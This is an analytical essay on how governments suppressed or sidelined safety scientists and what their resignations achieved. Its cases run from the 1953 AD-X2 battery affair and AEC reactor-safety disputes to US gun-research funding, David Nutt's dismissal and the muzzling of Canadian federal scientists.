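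The best evidence that managers took the risk of resignations seriously is a memo of 13 April 1953 from W. S. Hinman, who ran the Bureau's weapons divisions, including one working on guided missiles. He warned that unless the government resolved the matter fairly, his staff would accept the high salaries that industry kept offering them, and his divisions would be useless within a year. Hinman was defending his director and may have exaggerated, but the Bureau had reason to take outside offers seriously, because it had lost staff to them before, even without political interference. NIST's *The Tide of Commerce and Industry* records that over 78% of the Bureau's appointed staff left in the seven months after the 1918 armistice, many of them for twice the salary.

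Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body, to review the Bureau's work on AD-X2. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed in the meantime. On 17 April, the day before the resignation was due to take effect, Weeks announced that Astin would remain temporarily. He made the arrangement permanent on 21 August. The Academy's reports, published in October, vindicated the tests and the Bureau's conduct. Weeks may have known their findings by August, but the review had not started when he first retreated in April.

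Collective protest probably worked because Weeks had little to gain from the fight. He was risking a missile programme and his relations with most of American science for one small company's powder. The staff could credibly threaten to leave, and thousands of scientists outside the Bureau could complain without endangering their jobs. Astin also helped, because he was so mild and correct that even hostile senators liked him. Martin contrasts him with his predecessor, Edward Condon, whose outspoken liberalism had made him a target during the Red Scare.

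The protest saved the director's job but did much less to get his finding released or acted on. The Post Office dropped its fraud order altogether, saying it could not prove Ritchie meant to deceive anyone, and Ritchie went back to selling AD-X2. The National Bureau of Standards' full account of its tests, *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), carried a notice that only the Commerce Department could release it. As far as the official historian could determine, nobody ever lifted the ban on the circular, and the copies stayed in an attic.

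Soon afterwards, the Bureau also lost about 2,000 people, including the staff whose threat to leave had mattered most, when the government moved the Bureau's weapons work to new military laboratories. The official history partly blames the AD-X2 affair for this, but NIST's *The Crucial Decade*, from an earlier official history, considers the Korean War a much greater threat to the Bureau than the battery dispute. Most of the loss was a transfer within the government, so staff totals for these years would wrongly suggest a huge exodus in response to Weeks.

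### An agency with two jobs

Walker (1992) explains in *Containing the Atom* that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. The AEC, which also built nuclear weapons, therefore had a conflict of interest. An official who delayed a reactor over a safety doubt was holding up an industry that the agency was supposed to encourage.

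Few of the people who studied reactor safety worked for the Commission directly. In 1969 it had about 7,200 employees, while its contractors employed about 125,000 people on its work. The University of California ran the Livermore weapons laboratory, the chemical company Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and Aerojet Nuclear ran much of the reactor safety research at a test station in Idaho. The Commission could therefore put pressure on a researcher without dismissing anyone, either by canceling a project or by relying on the contractor's wish to keep the Commission as a customer.

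### Gofman and Tamplin

The first big dispute was over routine radiation. Federal guidelines allowed the general population an average of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year from nuclear power and other peaceful uses of atomic energy. In October 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who studied the health effects of radiation at Livermore, presented a paper calling for a tenfold cut in this limit. Garrison-Morton's *Low dose radiation and cancer* summarises the paper. Gofman later told Mother Earth News that he and Tamplin had found the cancer risk per unit of radiation to be 20 times the official estimates.

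By early 1970, Gofman and Tamplin were saying that exposure at the permitted level of 0.17 rads a year would eventually cause about 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year in the United States. A person exposed at that level receives about five rads by the age of 30. Gofman and Tamplin estimated that each rad raised the rate of fatal cancer by about 2%, so five would raise it by about 10%. About 320,000 Americans were dying of cancer each year, so a 10% increase meant about 32,000 more deaths.

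The Commission rejected their conclusion, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970) records. The most obvious objection was that 0.17 rads was a ceiling. Nuclear plants exposed the public to a tiny fraction of it, and nobody proposed exposing the whole population to that much. The 2% was also uncertain. It came largely from people who had received high doses quickly, such as atomic bomb survivors and patients treated with X-rays. To apply it to small doses spread over decades, Gofman and Tamplin had to assume that risk is strictly proportional to dose. If cells repair most of the damage from radiation received slowly, the true risk is lower. Gofman accepted that repair happens, but argued in *Government Radiation Tests*, a later letter to the Los Angeles Times, that cells repair some injuries wrongly and others not at all. Critics also doubted that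 radiation raises the rate of every kind of cancer by the same percentage.

Calabrese's *The Gofman-Tamplin Cancer Risk Controversy* traces the creation of a National Academy of Sciences committee on radiation risk to Gofman's Senate testimony in early 1970. In 1972 the committee estimated that exposure at the limit would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 deaths a year. Its most likely figure, about 6,000, was less than a fifth of Gofman and Tamplin's. But the committee agreed with Gofman and Tamplin's main point, that the limit was needlessly high. By then the Commission had proposed much stricter limits on what reactors could release.

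Gofman complained that Livermore punished him and Tamplin. By his account, the laboratory took away all but one of Tamplin's dozen or so staff, and the Commission later stopped funding his own research on chromosomes and cancer. An oral history of Gofman published by ORAU, a consortium of universities, has sections on how colleagues ostracised the two men and how the Commission responded with sanctions. Livermore's managers denied retaliating. It is hard to tell punishment from a tight budget without a comparison with Livermore's other biomedical groups. Gofman stepped down as an associate director in 1968, before the dispute, so the loss of that title is not evidence of punishment. He returned to the university at Berkeley in 1973, and Tamplin went to work for an environmental group.

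### Cooling a reactor that has lost its water

The dispute over emergency cooling concerned a rare kind of accident with far worse consequences. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel, who sympathized with the critics, described the dispute soon afterwards in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974).

The core of a large reactor of the time held about a hundred tons of uranium inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes. Water flowing between the tubes carried the heat away and kept their metal at about 600°F. The water also slowed the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would therefore stop, but the radioactive products of earlier fission would keep decaying and give off enough heat to melt the core. An emergency system had to refill the core with water within about a minute.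 If it failed, the fuel would start to melt within minutes and could burn through the steel vessel around it within an hour.

Engineers had never tested emergency cooling in a full-sized reactor, so they relied on computer programs to predict what the emergency water would do. In November and December 1970, researchers in Idaho checked the programs with a small model of a reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a broken pipe and then injected emergency water. The programs had predicted that the emergency water would reach the model core, but escaping steam swept it out through the same break. The model differed too much from a power reactor for the tests to prove that real emergency systems would fail. But the tests did show that the programs could be badly wrong, and the Atomic Energy Commission had little else with which to judge real systems.

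By then utilities were investing tens of billions of dollars in reactors, and every month of delay cost them millions. A Commission task force wrote interim safety rules in a few weeks, and the commissioners adopted them on 29 June 1971. Every reactor running or awaiting a licence could meet them. Four weeks earlier Morris Rosen, who led the branch that analysed how reactor systems would perform, and his deputy Robert Colmar had objected to the whole approach. They told the task force that the computer programs could not predict how emergency cooling would perform well enough to provide a clear basis for licences.

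Researchers at Oak Ridge had meanwhile heated fuel tubes to see how they would behave without water. The tubes swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the peak the new rules allowed. Swollen tubes could block the channels through which the emergency water had to flow, but the task force's calculations assumed the core would keep its shape. The Commission cancelled the experiments in June 1971, soon after the first results came in. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge, protested that nobody really knew what would happen in a core that lost its coolant.

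The Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at MIT, took up the issue. Its main experts were the physicist Henry Kendall and Daniel Ford, an economist in his twenties. When they visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised that the researchers largely agreed with them. Kendall had calculated from Oak Ridge data that about 85% of the fuel tubes could contribute to blocking 70% to 100% of a cooling channel. A senior Oak Ridge manager reported to the Commission that Kendall had used the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

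### What the researchers said on the stand

The Commission opened national hearings on the interim rules in January 1972, and they ran on and off until July 1973. Ford and Kendall (1974) recorded that the hearing board consisted of Commission employees. The participants were the Commission's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups advised by the Union of Concerned Scientists. The citizens' groups could cross-examine witnesses and had obtained many internal memos by threatening to sue. They received other documents in unmarked envelopes.

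Some researchers were more openly critical under cross-examination than in their written testimony. Philip Rittenhouse, who had worked on the cancelled fuel tests at Oak Ridge, submitted bland written testimony but sharply criticised the rules on the stand. He said that many colleagues shared his doubts, and when a lawyer challenged him, he read out a list of 28 names. The same lawyer asked whether any members of the task force could not personally support the official testimony, and Norman Lauben raised his hand. The task force's chairman disagreed with Lauben's technical objection but admitted that Lauben understood the subject better than he did.

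The clearest evidence of political subordination came from Idaho. Curtis Haire, who managed Aerojet's safety programme, testified that the Commission reviewed his reports before publication. Aerojet had to remove nearly all discussion of what the failed tests implied for real emergency systems. The reviewers worked for Milton Shaw, whose division developed new reactors and also controlled the funding for safety research. Asked whether his office was censoring the Idaho reports, Shaw said that it was, in the lawyer's sense of the word. He defended this as a way to keep reports factual and free of speculation. Haire said that Shaw's staff were not disputing the reports' technical judgements. He believed they wanted to avoid answering questions from the public about nuclear safety, and said that Shaw's deputy had told him so.

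The decision to keep licensing reactors would have been policy override if the commissioners accepted that the programs were unreliable but thought a serious pipe break too unlikely to justify years of delay. However, Haire testified that the Commission had also removed the most important part from the published findings.

Some of those who spoke soon changed jobs. The Commission had moved Rosen to an advisory post in January 1972, as the hearings were starting. He said he had to consider it a promotion, and he later left the agency. Colmar asked for a transfer. After Haire's testimony, Aerojet took him out of safety and put him in charge of "program development", but denied that this was a reprisal. The company's president had warned that employees whose comments damaged relations with the Commission might not keep their positions. At Oak Ridge, according to Primack and von Hippel, the director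 Alvin Weinberg could protect staff who had fallen out of favour only by moving them to work outside Shaw's control. Moves within an employer would not count as separations, but each took an experienced person off the subject.

The Commission was not uniformly hostile. Its chairman, James Schlesinger, asked Weinberg to tell the Oak Ridge witnesses to give their views without reservation. The critics objected that they could not question the Commission's independent safety advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but the advisers themselves did not want to testify. The committee told Schlesinger in a letter, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), that the public should receive its advice only in written reports that its members had agreed on.

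At the end of 1973, the Commission lowered the highest permitted temperature of the fuel tubes from 2,300°F to 2,200°F, a smaller change than the critics wanted. It refused to shut down or reduce the power of twenty plants, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal (*Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The court judged only whether the agency had acted reasonably and lawfully, not whether the cooling would work. Better evidence for the Commission came in the late 1970s, when Idaho researchers cut off the coolant to a small working reactor and the fuel stayed cooler than the computer programs had predicted. The critics were right that the tests had not been done, but their worst fears about the results were probably too pessimistic.

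### People who left

Weinberg had directed Oak Ridge since 1955 and strongly favoured nuclear power. In his memoir, *The First Nuclear Era* (1994), he recalled that Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the committee that oversaw the Commission, told him that if he was worried about reactor safety, it might be time to leave nuclear energy. Weinberg lost the directorship at the end of 1973. Reactor design was another source of friction. Oak Ridge was developing a reactor fuelled with molten salt, while Shaw and Holifield were committed to a rival design, and the Commission had ended the Oak Ridge project earlier that year. Weinberg moved to an energy research post in Washington and then founded a research institute in Oak Ridge.

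Carl Hocevar was more junior and left on his own initiative. He worked for Aerojet in Idaho on the programs that predicted fuel temperatures. In September 1974 he resigned with a public letter to the Commission, saying that he wanted to be free to tell people about the dangers. He then joined the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Congress abolished the Commission a few weeks later. The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave licensing and regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had its own research office. The Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and the development of reactors. The cooling hearings had strengthened the case for a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power, but the White House had also wanted a single agency for research on all kinds of energy since the oil embargo of 1973. The Commission had already begun to reform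 itself in 1973, when its new chairwoman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw, who then left.

Resignations continued after the split. Robert Pollard, who managed licence reviews at the NRC, left early in 1976 and said on national television that the agency was ignoring serious safety problems. He too joined the Union of Concerned Scientists. On 2 February that year three engineers, Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor, resigned together from General Electric's reactor business in California. They then campaigned for a state ballot measure to restrict nuclear power, but voters rejected it in June. The NRC and General Electric replied that they already knew of the problems the men described and were working on them. The General Electric case is not political subordination, because the engineers worked for a private manufacturer and objected to its product, but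 it does show that engineers who had left the industry could find an audience.

Hirschman expected an organisation to face less pressure when its critics leave, because it no longer hears their protests. These engineers' criticism reached more people after they left. An Aerojet employee risked his job by criticising the Commission, but a former employee could testify before Congress and appear on the evening news. Each departure also left the laboratories with one fewer person to challenge the next draft report.

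These departures are well known because the people who left wanted publicity or were already prominent, so they provide almost no evidence of how common such departures were. The Commission's contractors employed well over 100,000 people, and nobody counted how many safety researchers left because of interference, how many stayed and kept quiet, or how many students chose another field. Rittenhouse's list provides limited evidence. He listed 28 people with reservations about the rules, only a few of whom criticised them in public, but he chose people he knew, and people with reservations may not have wanted to leave. Nuclear companies were also expanding fast in the early 1970s and needed experienced engineers, so some people probably left the laboratories for better pay.

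From the mid-1960s, University of Pittsburgh physician Thomas Mancuso held an AEC contract to study the health of nuclear workers, including those at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington state. In 1974 a state health official, Samuel Milham, found signs of excess cancer among Hanford workers. Mancuso had not found an excess, but he refused to endorse a press statement rebutting Milham because he considered his results too preliminary. The Energy Research and Development Administration, which had inherited the contract, later decided to end it in mid-1977 and give the work to contractors at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It cited Mancuso's approaching retirement, although he had no immediate plans to retire.

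That decision may have been a punishment for Mancuso's refusal to reassure the public. It cannot have been a punishment for alarming results, because he had none of his own yet. In 1976 he brought in two British researchers, Alice Stewart and George Kneale, and late in 1977 they published a paper concluding that doses within the legal limits had caused some of the workers' cancer deaths. Other statisticians who analysed the Hanford records found no general excess of cancer, though two types became more common at higher doses. The 1974 split had separated the licensing of power reactors from their promotion, but it left research on the health of weapons workers with the agency that ran the weapons plants. The government did not transfer those studies to its health department until 1990.

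## Gun injuries, drug harms and Canadian federal science, 1996–2019

Thomas Mancuso lost a single contract in 1977, and other scientists continued studying the Hanford workers. After 1996, the main US agency for injury research stopped almost all its work on guns, so everyone in the field lost a source of funding. In Britain in 2009, a minister dismissed his chief drugs adviser but had no control over the adviser's university job. In Canada, Stephen Harper's government (2006–2015) required federal scientists to get permission before speaking to journalists. It also cut their budgets, which makes the effect of the restrictions hard to isolate.

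### A gun in the home

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, began funding research on gun deaths in the 1980s, treating them much like deaths in car crashes. The most controversial study was *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (1993), by the emergency physician Arthur Kellermann and colleagues. They matched homicide victims killed in their own homes in three urban counties with neighbours of the same sex and race and a similar age. Among the 388 matched pairs, 45% of the victims' households had kept a gun, compared with 36% of the neighbours'. After allowing for other differences, such as illegal drug use and earlier violence in the household, they estimated that the odds of a homicide in the home were 2.7 times as high in households that kept a gun. Nearly all the extra risk was of being killed by a relative or intimate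 acquaintance.

The design could not rule out that some people bought guns because they were already in danger. A woman whose former husband is threatening her, for example, may buy a gun for protection, but she was already more likely than her neighbour to be killed. The team adjusted for known fights and arrests but not for unreported threats, and did not count the times a gun owner frightened off an intruder. These are ordinary scientific objections, and further studies could have addressed them.

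The National Rifle Association (NRA) accused the CDC of bias and lobbied Congress to abolish its injury centre. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*, Kellermann recalled that the NRA's lobbying arm wrote to tell him it now had a file in his name at its headquarters. The critics could point to the centre's director, Mark Rosenberg, who had told the Washington Post in 1994 that he wanted Americans to see guns as they had come to see cigarettes, as dirty, deadly and banned. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2019), was still arguing that Kellermann's 1993 study had taken "an advocacy position". But Kellermann had measured a risk, and that is safety research regardless of what the centre's director hoped people would do about it.

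### One sentence and $2.6 million

In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a provision to the following year's spending bill that none of the CDC's money for injury prevention "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". The provision, known as the Dickey Amendment, did not ban research.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019), an earlier version of the bill would have cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had reportedly spent on gun research the year before. The final law left the total unchanged, but the accompanying report assigned the same amount to the study of traumatic brain injury. That instruction was not legally binding, but an agency that ignores the committees that fund it can expect less money in the next budget.

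CDC officials later told Congress's auditors that they had read the amendment as a ban on advocacy, not research. They had limited gun research because they had lost the money and learned that they might lose more if the work continued. Rosenberg told PolitiFact that the amendment was a warning. Its vagueness made the warning more effective, since a federal employee who willfully spends money for a purpose Congress has not funded can go to prison for up to two years. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the amendment left officials and researchers unsure what they could study.

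In 2011, Congress extended the same restriction to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. The NIH told the auditors that it did not find the wording so limiting, and it continued to support research on firearm safety. The threat to the budget probably explains why the NIH and the CDC reacted differently. The CDC's injury centre was small, and Congress had just redirected the exact amount the centre spent on gun research, while the NIH had a budget of tens of billions of dollars and had suffered no matching cut.

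Dickey defended his amendment by saying the CDC had shown "an emotional antigun agenda". If advocacy had been the only concern, the amendment would have been enough. But Congress also took away the $2.6 million that had paid for research, which it would hardly have done if Kellermann had found that guns protected the people who kept them. The amendment alone might pass as a rule against lobbying with public money, but the loss of funding was political subordination. Dickey came to regret the outcome, and in 2015 he publicly asked Congress to fund the research.

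### How much research was missing

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*, estimated how much research the United States would have done on guns if it had treated them like other causes of death. They took the 30 leading causes, found the death rate for each between 2004 and 2014, and added up the federal funding and the publications on each from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted a line of the form

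log(funding) = a + b × log(deaths per 100,000 people)

and another for publications. The line gives the funding that a typical cause with a given death rate received. The distance between a cause and the line measures how far that cause was favoured or neglected.

Based on the death rate from gun violence, Stark and Shah predicted that research on it would receive $1.4 billion over the period and produce 38,897 publications. It received $22 million, or 1.6% of the predicted funding, and produced 1,738 publications, or 4.5% of the predicted number. Relative to deaths, gun violence was the least researched of the 30 causes and the second least funded. The figures cover federal agencies together, so the NIH's more relaxed reading of the law had evidently not made up for the CDC's withdrawal.

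Falls were the only cause with a bigger funding shortfall, and no lobby was trying to stop research on them. The government neglects injuries in general compared with diseases, so some of the shortfall for guns would probably have existed without Dickey. But gun violence also had less funding and fewer publications than car accidents or poisonings, which are fairer comparisons. Stark and Shah also noted that guns killed about as many people as sepsis but received 0.7% as much funding, and The Trace (2017) reported that critics objected to this comparison. Death certificates often record the illness that led to sepsis instead of sepsis itself, so its true toll is much higher. Correcting this would move one point out of 30 and barely change the prediction for guns.

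A bigger weakness is that Stark and Shah compared causes of death over a single period, so they could not tell whether the gap existed before 1996. Ted Alcorn, who worked for the gun control group Everytown for Gun Safety, counted publications over five decades. In *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period* (2016), he reports that the field grew quickly until the mid-1990s, and that its share of all scientific research then fell by 64% over 15 years. Everytown's press release, *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016), wrongly described this as a 64% fall in the number of articles, which had stayed roughly level while the rest of science expanded. The timing fits the view that Congress stopped the field from growing, but gun homicides also fell sharply in the 1990s, and some researchers may have found the subject less urgent.

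### Who stayed in the field

Alcorn put the number of researchers actively publishing on gun violence at about a dozen in any given year, while the figure in his employer's press release is a few dozen. Either number is very small for a problem that killed more than 30,000 Americans a year.

The best evidence on new entrants comes from the epidemiologist Douglas Wiebe, who drew a family tree of the field in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* (2024). He counted as a founder anyone whose first lead-author paper on firearms had no senior author already established in the subject. People who later published their own first papers under a founder were the second generation, and so on. His totals imply 12 new founders in the 1980s, 17 in the 1990s, 17 in the 2000s and 31 in the 2010s. The number of new founders therefore stopped increasing for a decade but did not collapse.

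Only 35% of second-generation gun researchers had produced third-generation authors by late 2023, though some were still too junior to have trained anyone. Most of the 24 third-generation authors had appeared in the previous five years. Wiebe started from prominent authors he knew and followed their co-authors, so he probably missed many people who wrote one paper on guns and moved to a safer subject, the group it would be most useful to count. His data would also omit a medical student who considered gun research in 1998 but chose to study car crashes instead.

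Some researchers who stayed found other funding. Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, spent about a million dollars of his own money on his research programme. In 2016 California agreed to give the university $1 million a year for five years to run a centre on firearm violence.

### The money comes back

After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama told the CDC to resume research on gun violence. Congress did not provide the money, so the order had little effect. In 2018 Congress acknowledged, in a statement attached to a spending law, that the CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence, but it again provided no funding.

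In December 2019 Congress appropriated $25 million for gun injury research in fiscal 2020, split equally between the CDC and the NIH. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* describes it as the first appropriation specifically for such research since the amendment. Research resumed even though Dickey's sentence stayed in the law, which is further evidence that funding had mattered more than the amendment's wording. Congress renewed the funding in each of the next four budgets, bringing the total to $125 million, according to the gun control group Giffords. Publications increased, including those that reported no federal support. Giffords cites researchers who speculate that federal money makes the subject respectable and so attracts scientists and other funders. But publications had already begun to recover in 2013 and 2014, so public alarm about mass shootings may account for some of the growth.

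Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, found that five federal agencies awarded about $54 million a year in grants between 2020 and 2022, most of it from the NIH. Their methods differ from Stark and Shah's, but the increase is far too large for that to explain. The increase may not last, however. In its fiscal 2026 budget request, made in 2025, the White House proposed closing the CDC's injury centre, and in February 2026 Lin and colleagues called federal support "precarious". Congress decides on the money every year, so someone starting a doctorate on gun injuries has to plan five years of training and a later career without knowing whether the funding will continue.

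### David Nutt's ranking

British law sorts illegal drugs into three classes, with the heaviest penalties for class A. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a body of outside experts, advises ministers on each drug's class. Its members were unpaid and earned their living elsewhere. David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist at the University of Bristol, became its chair in 2008.

The year before, Nutt and colleagues had published a ranking of 20 drugs in the *Lancet*. Experts scored each drug from zero to three on nine kinds of harm, covering physical damage, dependence and effects on society, and the researchers averaged the scores. Heroin and cocaine ranked highest, alcohol fifth, tobacco ninth, cannabis 11th and ecstasy, a class A drug, 18th. According to the Institute of Alcohol Studies' *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*, alcohol ranked as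 more harmful than most class B drugs and every class C drug.

The ranking depended on expert opinion and on giving every kind of harm the same weight. Somebody who cared mainly about deaths from a single dose would have ranked the drugs differently. A drug's harm to society also depends on how many people use it, which the law affects. Alcohol might do less damage than cannabis in a country that banned alcohol and let supermarkets sell cannabis.

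The government overruled the council in January 2009, when it moved cannabis up from class C to class B, and again a few weeks later, when it refused to move ecstasy down from class A. The Partnership to End Addiction's *U.K. Drug Czar Fired for Saying Illegal Drugs Less Harmful Than Alcohol* quotes Nutt's complaint that ministers were making scientific decisions before they had consulted their experts.

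In July 2009 Nutt gave a lecture at King's College London. Richard Garside's research charity had invited him, and it published an edited version in late October (Garside, *Open letter to the Home Secretary*). Nutt said that cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. He also said that the people who wanted ecstasy moved to a lower class had "won the intellectual argument" (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). On 30 October, the day after the charity published the lecture, the home secretary, Alan Johnson, asked Nutt to resign.

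### Can an adviser campaign?

Johnson argued that a chief adviser could not campaign publicly against the government's decisions, as Smith (2009) reported on the political website LabourList. This is a reasonable position. Ministers answer to voters for drug policy, and they may weigh things that a harm score leaves out, such as how teenagers would interpret a drug's move to a lower class. When the chair of an official council attacks the policy, people may not know whether they are hearing scientific advice or the chair's own politics. Nutt was also free to say what he liked after he left the post.

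Overruling the council on cannabis and ecstasy was policy override, to the extent that ministers accepted its account of the harms. The dismissal is harder to classify, because Johnson did not hide or alter a finding, and anyone could read the *Lancet* paper. Johnson could fairly object when Nutt said that the reformers had won the argument over ecstasy, since that was a comment on policy. But the risk of psychosis from cannabis is a finding. Stevenson's *Chief drugs advisor sacked* reports the Home Office's complaint that Nutt's comments damaged its efforts to give the public clear messages about the dangers of drugs. An adviser who had lectured that cannabis was more dangerous than people thought would surely have kept his job. The dismissal was therefore at least partly punishment for an unwelcome finding, and Johnson's argument fails on that part.

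Two members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned within days. Corbyn (2009) reported in *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal* that this left 28. Three more resigned after the council met Johnson on 10 November. Five of the 30 members who remained after Nutt's dismissal therefore left in under two weeks, a high rate for any organisation. But they gave up no salary or laboratory, and Nutt kept his academic career, so the episode is weak evidence of what a government employee with a pension would have done. Most members stayed even though they had little to lose by leaving.

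Les King, a former senior chemist on the ACMD, had already told *Chemistry World* that he would join a rival body. Nutt launched it in January 2010 as the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, with money from a hedge fund manager. That November he and two colleagues published a new ranking of drugs in the *Lancet*, based on 16 kinds of harm with different weights. Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, ahead of heroin with 55. Like the engineers who left the nuclear industry in the 1970s, Nutt probably reached more people after losing his official position.

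The protests also led the government to publish its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010, which recognised advisers' academic freedom and their right to speak to the media about their work. Ministers were to explain publicly why they had rejected advice. In return, advisers had to respect the government's right to consider factors other than science, and neither side was to undermine "mutual trust". Critics thought this last clause would let a future minister dismiss an adviser as Nutt had been dismissed.

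The council's veterinary member, Polly Taylor, resigned days later, saying she did not trust ministers to treat its advice properly. By law the council had to include someone experienced in veterinary medicine, so her departure raised doubts about whether it could lawfully advise on mephedrone, a stimulant that ministers were hurrying to ban. The ban went ahead, and in 2011 Parliament removed the requirement for particular kinds of expertise, so members who resigned would have less power to obstruct ministers.

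### Asking permission in Canada

Canadian federal scientists could once speak to journalists directly. In November 2007, Environment Canada began requiring that its communications staff coordinate all interviews, and other departments adopted similar rules. Approval could take days, and reporters had often called somebody else by then. Press officers sat in on interviews, and in 2012 they shadowed government scientists at a polar research conference in Montreal.

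Kristi Miller, who worked for the fisheries department, published research in the journal *Science* on why so many Pacific salmon were dying, and officials then stopped her from discussing it with the press. She later testified to a public inquiry. The government argued that it needed to control what its employees said, according to The Narwhal (2013). Many employers have such rules, and the Canadian ones were not aimed only at awkward results. Officials also blocked interviews with Scott Dallimore, a geologist who had written about a flood 13,000 years ago, a subject unlikely to embarrass any minister. The rules became political subordination only when officials used them against unwelcome findings, and outsiders often cannot tell when that happened.

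The cuts are similarly ambiguous. The scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), listed many of them in *Vanishing Science* (2014). The fisheries department ended its programme on ocean contaminants. Environment Canada disbanded a team of seven scientists who measured pollution from smokestacks. The government also withdrew from the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, where researchers had deliberately polluted small lakes to study the effects. All this was safety research, and some of it was inconvenient for a government that wanted to expand oil and mining. But Environment Canada lost 17.5% of its science budget between 2008 and 2013, and the National Research Council, which did much of its work for industry, lost 17.2%. These figures make the cuts look more like general austerity, though they do not show how managers chose which programmes to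 close within each department.

### What the union's surveys found

In June 2013 the union PIPSC hired the polling firm Environics to survey 15,398 federal scientists, engineers and researchers, of whom 4,069 (26%) replied. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reported that 24% of respondents were often or sometimes asked to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons. This figure includes requests from businesses, campaigners and other departments. For requests from managers and political staff alone, it was 19%.

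The union repeated the survey in 2017, when Justin Trudeau's Liberal government had been in office for about a year and a half. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* compares the results.

| Share of respondents who said that | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| they could not speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 53% |
| they could not warn the public about a harmful decision without fear of retaliation | 86% | 73% |
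| managers or press officers had stopped them answering a question | 37% | 20% |
| they knew of cases where their department had withheld information and misled people | 48% | 29% |
| they knew of cases where political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment | 50% | 23% |

The union gave margins of error of under two percentage points, but these are valid only if the people who replied were typical, and only 18.5% replied in 2017. In 2013, 677 respondents reported requests from managers to alter or omit findings. They made up over 4% of everyone invited, which is the minimum share even if nobody who ignored the survey had received such a request. The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence, because a thousand people may all have heard of the same case.

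The improvement is also smaller than it looks. The 2013 survey asked whether anyone had stopped respondents from answering questions in the previous five years, while the 2017 survey covered only the period since the 2015 election. Fewer people will report an incident over a shorter period even if incidents are just as frequent. The first two rows avoid this problem because they show answers to questions about the present. Those answers suggest that scientists felt much freer to talk about their own work but only a little safer about contradicting their department.

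Managers asked for changes more often than politicians' staff did. PIPSC's *A science roadmap for Canada’s future*, a later review of the surveys, put the share of respondents reporting requests from managers at 22% in 2013 and 13% in 2017, and from political staff at 15% and 5%. These shares probably leave out people who answered "not applicable", which would explain why they are higher than in the original report. Some managers may have been passing on what ministers wanted, or guessing at it. Others behaved the same way after the election as before, and one respondent had a director who "seems to not have gotten the memo".

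### A right to speak, by contract

The Liberals told federal scientists in November 2015 that they could speak to the media. The union wanted a protection that the next government could not simply withdraw, so in December 2016 it negotiated a clause in the scientists' collective agreements. The clause lets scientists speak about their research without being official spokespeople, Research Money reported. Departments with ten or more scientists also had to write scientific integrity policies. About 15,000 people gained this protection. In the United States, agencies' scientific integrity policies were mostly rules that a new administration could rewrite.

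According to the union's review, many scientists and managers do not know what the contract clause says, and only a handful of departments publish a complaints procedure. In 2024, 13% of respondents said managers had asked them to alter or omit findings, the same share as in 2017.

### Morale without departures

The surveys measured morale, but nobody properly measured how many scientists left. On recruitment, the union came closest by asking respondents whether they would recommend a career in their department to young scientists. The share who would "definitely" do so rose from 10% in 2013 to 21% in 2017 and 38% in 2021, then fell to 26% in 2024. The early rise is consistent with the end of the restrictions, but funding was also recovering in those years. The later fall is easier to explain by funding, because the share of scientists reporting cuts to their own programmes more than doubled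 between 2021 and 2024, from 25% to 52%, while reports of political interference rose only slightly.

Federal science and technology staff fell from about 39,000 in 2010–11 to 35,000 in 2014–15. This is a net figure, and the government was abolishing posts at the time. Hardly any records exist that would show how many people left over the restrictions. *The Federal Science Workforce* (2023), from the Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada, found that no institution was responsible for collecting data on all federal scientists. Data on moves within the public service did not include people's reasons. For resignations and retirements, analysts could do little more than compare scientists with other federal employees. We would still learn more from that comparison for 2007 to 2015, with scientists in contested subjects counted separately, than from the surveys.

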